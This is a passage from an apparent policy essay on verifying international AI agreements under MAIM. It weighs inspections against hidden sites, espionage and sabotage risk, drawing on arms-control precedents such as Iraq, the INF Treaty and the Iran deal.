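Better inspections of declared sites would barely help. When a dangerous project is hidden elsewhere, inspectors clear the declared site as often as they clear a harmless project, so the result provides no information about the hidden one. If inspectors never missed a dangerous project at a declared site, the 9.2% would fall only to 8.4%. Reducing the share of dangerous projects that are hidden from half to a tenth, without improving inspections, would lower the 9.2% to 3.5%. The example may be too optimistic, because agencies would probably flag hidden projects less often, and stricter inspections would give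 violators more reason to hide their projects.

Whether a clean result prevents an attack depends on which error the government fears more. Let *p* be the chance that the project is dangerous, *L* the harm from leaving a dangerous project alone, and *C* the harm from attacking a harmless one. If sabotage always works, attacking looks better when:

***p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C***

A government acting on the flag alone would attack if it considered a missed detection more than 5.4 times as harmful as a mistaken attack. After a clean inspection, the ratio would have to exceed 52, or only about 10 if half of the dangerous projects were hidden. A clean result would therefore not restrain a government that considers a missed detection far more harmful than a mistaken attack.

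Error rates depend partly on how inspectors set their alarms. Kimpson's power monitor, for example, raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows of readings look wrong. This rule can prevent many false accusations at declared sites, but it doesn't help find hidden sites.

### The trade-off between assurance and exposure

Inspections can also make the inspected state easier to defeat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this problem to explain why states seldom limit their weapons, even though an agreement could save both sides the cost of an arms race. They argue that monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both requirements, the states will not reach an agreement.

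Their model shows what determines the first requirement. Leaving out the discount they apply to later payoffs, a state has no reason to cheat secretly when:

**[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k***

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the agreement creates, which the cheater loses if caught. A successful cheater also loses it, because success becomes obvious. *G* is the gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying.

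Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If the effort has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring must detect it at least 33% of the time. If the chance of success is 20%, the required detection rate rises to 88%. An intelligence recursion that takes weeks and offers lasting dominance would have a high λ and a very large *G*, so it would require much better monitoring than a weapon that takes years to build.

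False alarms weaken the incentive to comply. Coe and Vaynman leave them out of their main model but note that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even when it complied.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most relevant case because inspections there failed to clear up a false alarm. Iraq had suspended its programs to develop weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to end those programs. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections because they could help Washington overthrow his regime.

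This fear had a basis, since the United States was supporting Saddam's domestic opponents and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to presidential palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. They needed to examine the Special Security Office, which concealed weapons programs and also protected Saddam. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. A government that closes a data center to inspectors because its intelligence agencies also use it could create the same impression.

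The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own most sensitive plants. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that the more limited inspections would provide enough transparency.

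Coe and Vaynman's cases come from arms races that account for almost 40% of global arming over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not how often exposure was the decisive obstacle. The theory is still useful for AI because it separates the complaint "we cannot see enough" from the complaint "they would see too much", which negotiators might otherwise confuse.

### Technologies that are hard to distinguish and widely used

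In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply integrated.

They call the combination of both problems a "dead zone". Their examples are cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. They find only one arms control agreement among these, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology is more isolated, so inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

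Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964, American negotiators could not easily distinguish Soviet military missiles from civilian space rockets, and the Soviet Union rejected the inspections they wanted. By the early 1970s, it was placing missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had become larger and still flew from known launch centers. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries reached an agreement on strategic weapons. Coe and Vaynman give more credit to better satellites. Both explanations suggest that, for AI, governments could improve their sensors or make permitted and forbidden facilities look different.

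Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone because the signs of its purpose may lie deep in source code and the technology will have uses almost everywhere. Their forecast is more about military applications than training limits. Daley places large computing clusters in between, because observers can find these industrial sites, but the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A threshold based on chips therefore has better prospects than one based on recursion.

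Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. This would require less access, but other states could respond only after the damage was done, so it would be a poor fit for MAIM, which depends on acting earlier.

### Inspection data as an aid to attack or imitation

Vaynman and Volpe warn that a rival could use information from civilian inspections to plan wartime targeting or peacetime sabotage. Under MAIM, states already threaten sabotage as a response, so the inspecting state would be gathering information about a site it may later attack.

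Satellites can find a very large data center, so its location is probably not much of a secret. Details from inside would be more useful to a saboteur, such as which building runs the automated researchers, where its cooling equipment is vulnerable, and which gateway carries its traffic. By making sabotage more likely to succeed, these details could make an attack more attractive even if the evidence of danger had not changed. In the earlier calculation, a flag alone justified an attack if a missed detection was more than 5.4 times as harmful as a mistaken attack. If sabotage works only half the time, that threshold rises to about 11. If inspection data then raise the success rate to 80%, the threshold falls to about seven.

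Baker and colleagues are less worried about declarations of computing equipment. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and suggest that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk of attack. This precedent is weaker for MAIM. An attack on a nuclear base could have led to nuclear war, whereas MAIM presents limited sabotage as a usable response and discourages states from hardening their projects.

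Negotiators can exempt the most sensitive sites from inspection. The nuclear deal between the US and Iran allowed extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that easy access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets. An AI agreement could similarly open commercial data centers to inspectors and keep military ones closed, but this would also show a violator where to put a forbidden project.

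Inspections could also let a rival copy algorithms. Baker and colleagues note that a few kilobytes could be enough to leak one. The rival could use a better training method in products and weapons unrelated to the inspection, and the inspected state could not take the knowledge back.

Software may be able to reduce this risk. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that code is easier to trust with secrets than a human inspector, because both governments can examine it beforehand and design it to retain nothing unnecessary. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated an arrangement in which the parties jointly inspected code and ran it on private data from several organizations. The inspecting state can also keep its test questions private, so a developer cannot train a model merely to pass them.

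Harack thinks existing confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, is probably good enough for commercial models but may not withstand a determined attack by the US or China. Even a perfect version would solve only the copying problem. It could hide a training method from an inspector, but an inspector on site would still see the building.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that attempts to solve one verification problem can make another worse. The argument has five steps:

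1. The inspected state fears what its rival could learn, so it restricts the information it provides.
2. With less information, the inspecting state becomes less certain that its rival is complying.
3. Politicians, security agencies and other domestic groups use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring.
5. More intrusive monitoring increases the original fear of espionage.

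AI could speed up this loop, because a system that is better at detecting forbidden training is also better at inferring other secrets from the same records. The inspected state will probably plan for the worst case, so a better monitoring tool could reduce the number of arrangements both governments accept.

The loop does not have to end in failure. If a demand for ten extra visits leads to further demands, each about half the size of the last, the total settles at about 20, but it keeps growing if each demand leads to another of equal size. Reciprocity can slow the process, as it did when the United States backed away from inspections it did not want at its own factories. However, domestic opponents of an agreement may not care about having to accept inspections in return, and they can always ask for more because what counts as adequate verification is partly a political judgment.

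Daley's main remedy is filterability, the ability to separate the evidence of compliance from other secrets. To achieve it, Daley would have the technical body that runs the inspections do the following:

- State what each method could reveal beyond the answer about compliance, and to what kind of adversary.
- Test how much leaks when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data.
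- Limit how long anyone may keep the data.
- Give the inspected state records it can audit.

A network gateway that releases only cryptographic fingerprints does better by this standard than a visiting expert, because the inspected state can check what left the gateway but not what the expert remembers.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes the opposite approach. Its technical body would give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Each country would then make its own assessment, so neither would have to trust the body's conclusions, but each would receive a detailed description of its rival's AI industry. Filterability protects those details but requires governments to trust a narrower answer, which they may refuse to do when a mistake could be disastrous.

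Daley would also set rules for joint tests of evasion methods. The parties would agree on the assumptions beforehand, disclose who paid for the tests, have others repeat them, and publish the range of uncertainty. A trusted panel could keep the most dangerous methods secret. Opponents would find it harder to use a new hypothetical evasion method to block an agreement. Daley expects these measures to slow the loop but not end it.

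### Whether partial transparency is enough

The best argument for accepting partial inspections, even when hidden sites remain possible, is that governments that reject them must still decide what to do about suspicious projects, but with worse evidence. In the illustrative calculation, inspections prevented more than 90 mistaken attacks whether or not violators used hidden sites. Inspections could also force a violator to use smaller clusters, which would slow the forbidden work and give intelligence agencies more time to find it.

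Coe and Vaynman's model supports this argument. In the model, monitoring can be imperfect as long as the chance of detection is high enough to make cheating a bad choice. Hostile governments can also reach agreements. A study in War on the Rocks found that states have reached them in both tense and calmer periods.

During the negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the officials also recognized that inspections would let Moscow confirm that Bonn was not secretly building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack. The case is encouraging, but it may not apply to AI, because data centers may not be isolated from the rest of a country's military power as West Germany's nuclear plants were.

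Skeptics reply that inspections can make a government too trusting. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US research organization, argues that Washington often avoids confronting violations to protect the arms control process, and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP, 2026). With AI, officials who had invested heavily in an agreement might treat a visit that found no violations as proof that the whole country was complying. In the calculation, they would put the chance of danger at 1.9% when it was really 9.2%, and they might cut back the intelligence work needed to find hidden sites.

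A government may also have practical reasons to keep quiet about a violation. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this "disclosure dilemma". Publishing the evidence can show the violator how to avoid detection next time, and can lead other states to conclude that cheating is common. If the government stays quiet, inspections will have detected the violation without producing a response. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after detection and what would make the response a deterrent.

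Inspections can also create new disputes. About 23% of the adverse findings in the calculation concern harmless projects. A government wrongly accused would know it was innocent and might suspect its rival of inventing a pretext, while the rival would point to the 77% chance that the project was dangerous. Without inspections, the accused government might never have learned it was under suspicion.

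NIPP's warning about leniency is plausible, but Iraq shows that Washington can also be too suspicious. The history does not establish that inspections usually cause either error. Inspectors could reduce both risks by limiting each finding to a place and a period, for example "no training run above 10²⁵ operations at this site in the past 90 days". Officials would then have to estimate separately what might be happening elsewhere, and keep funding the intelligence that estimate depends on.
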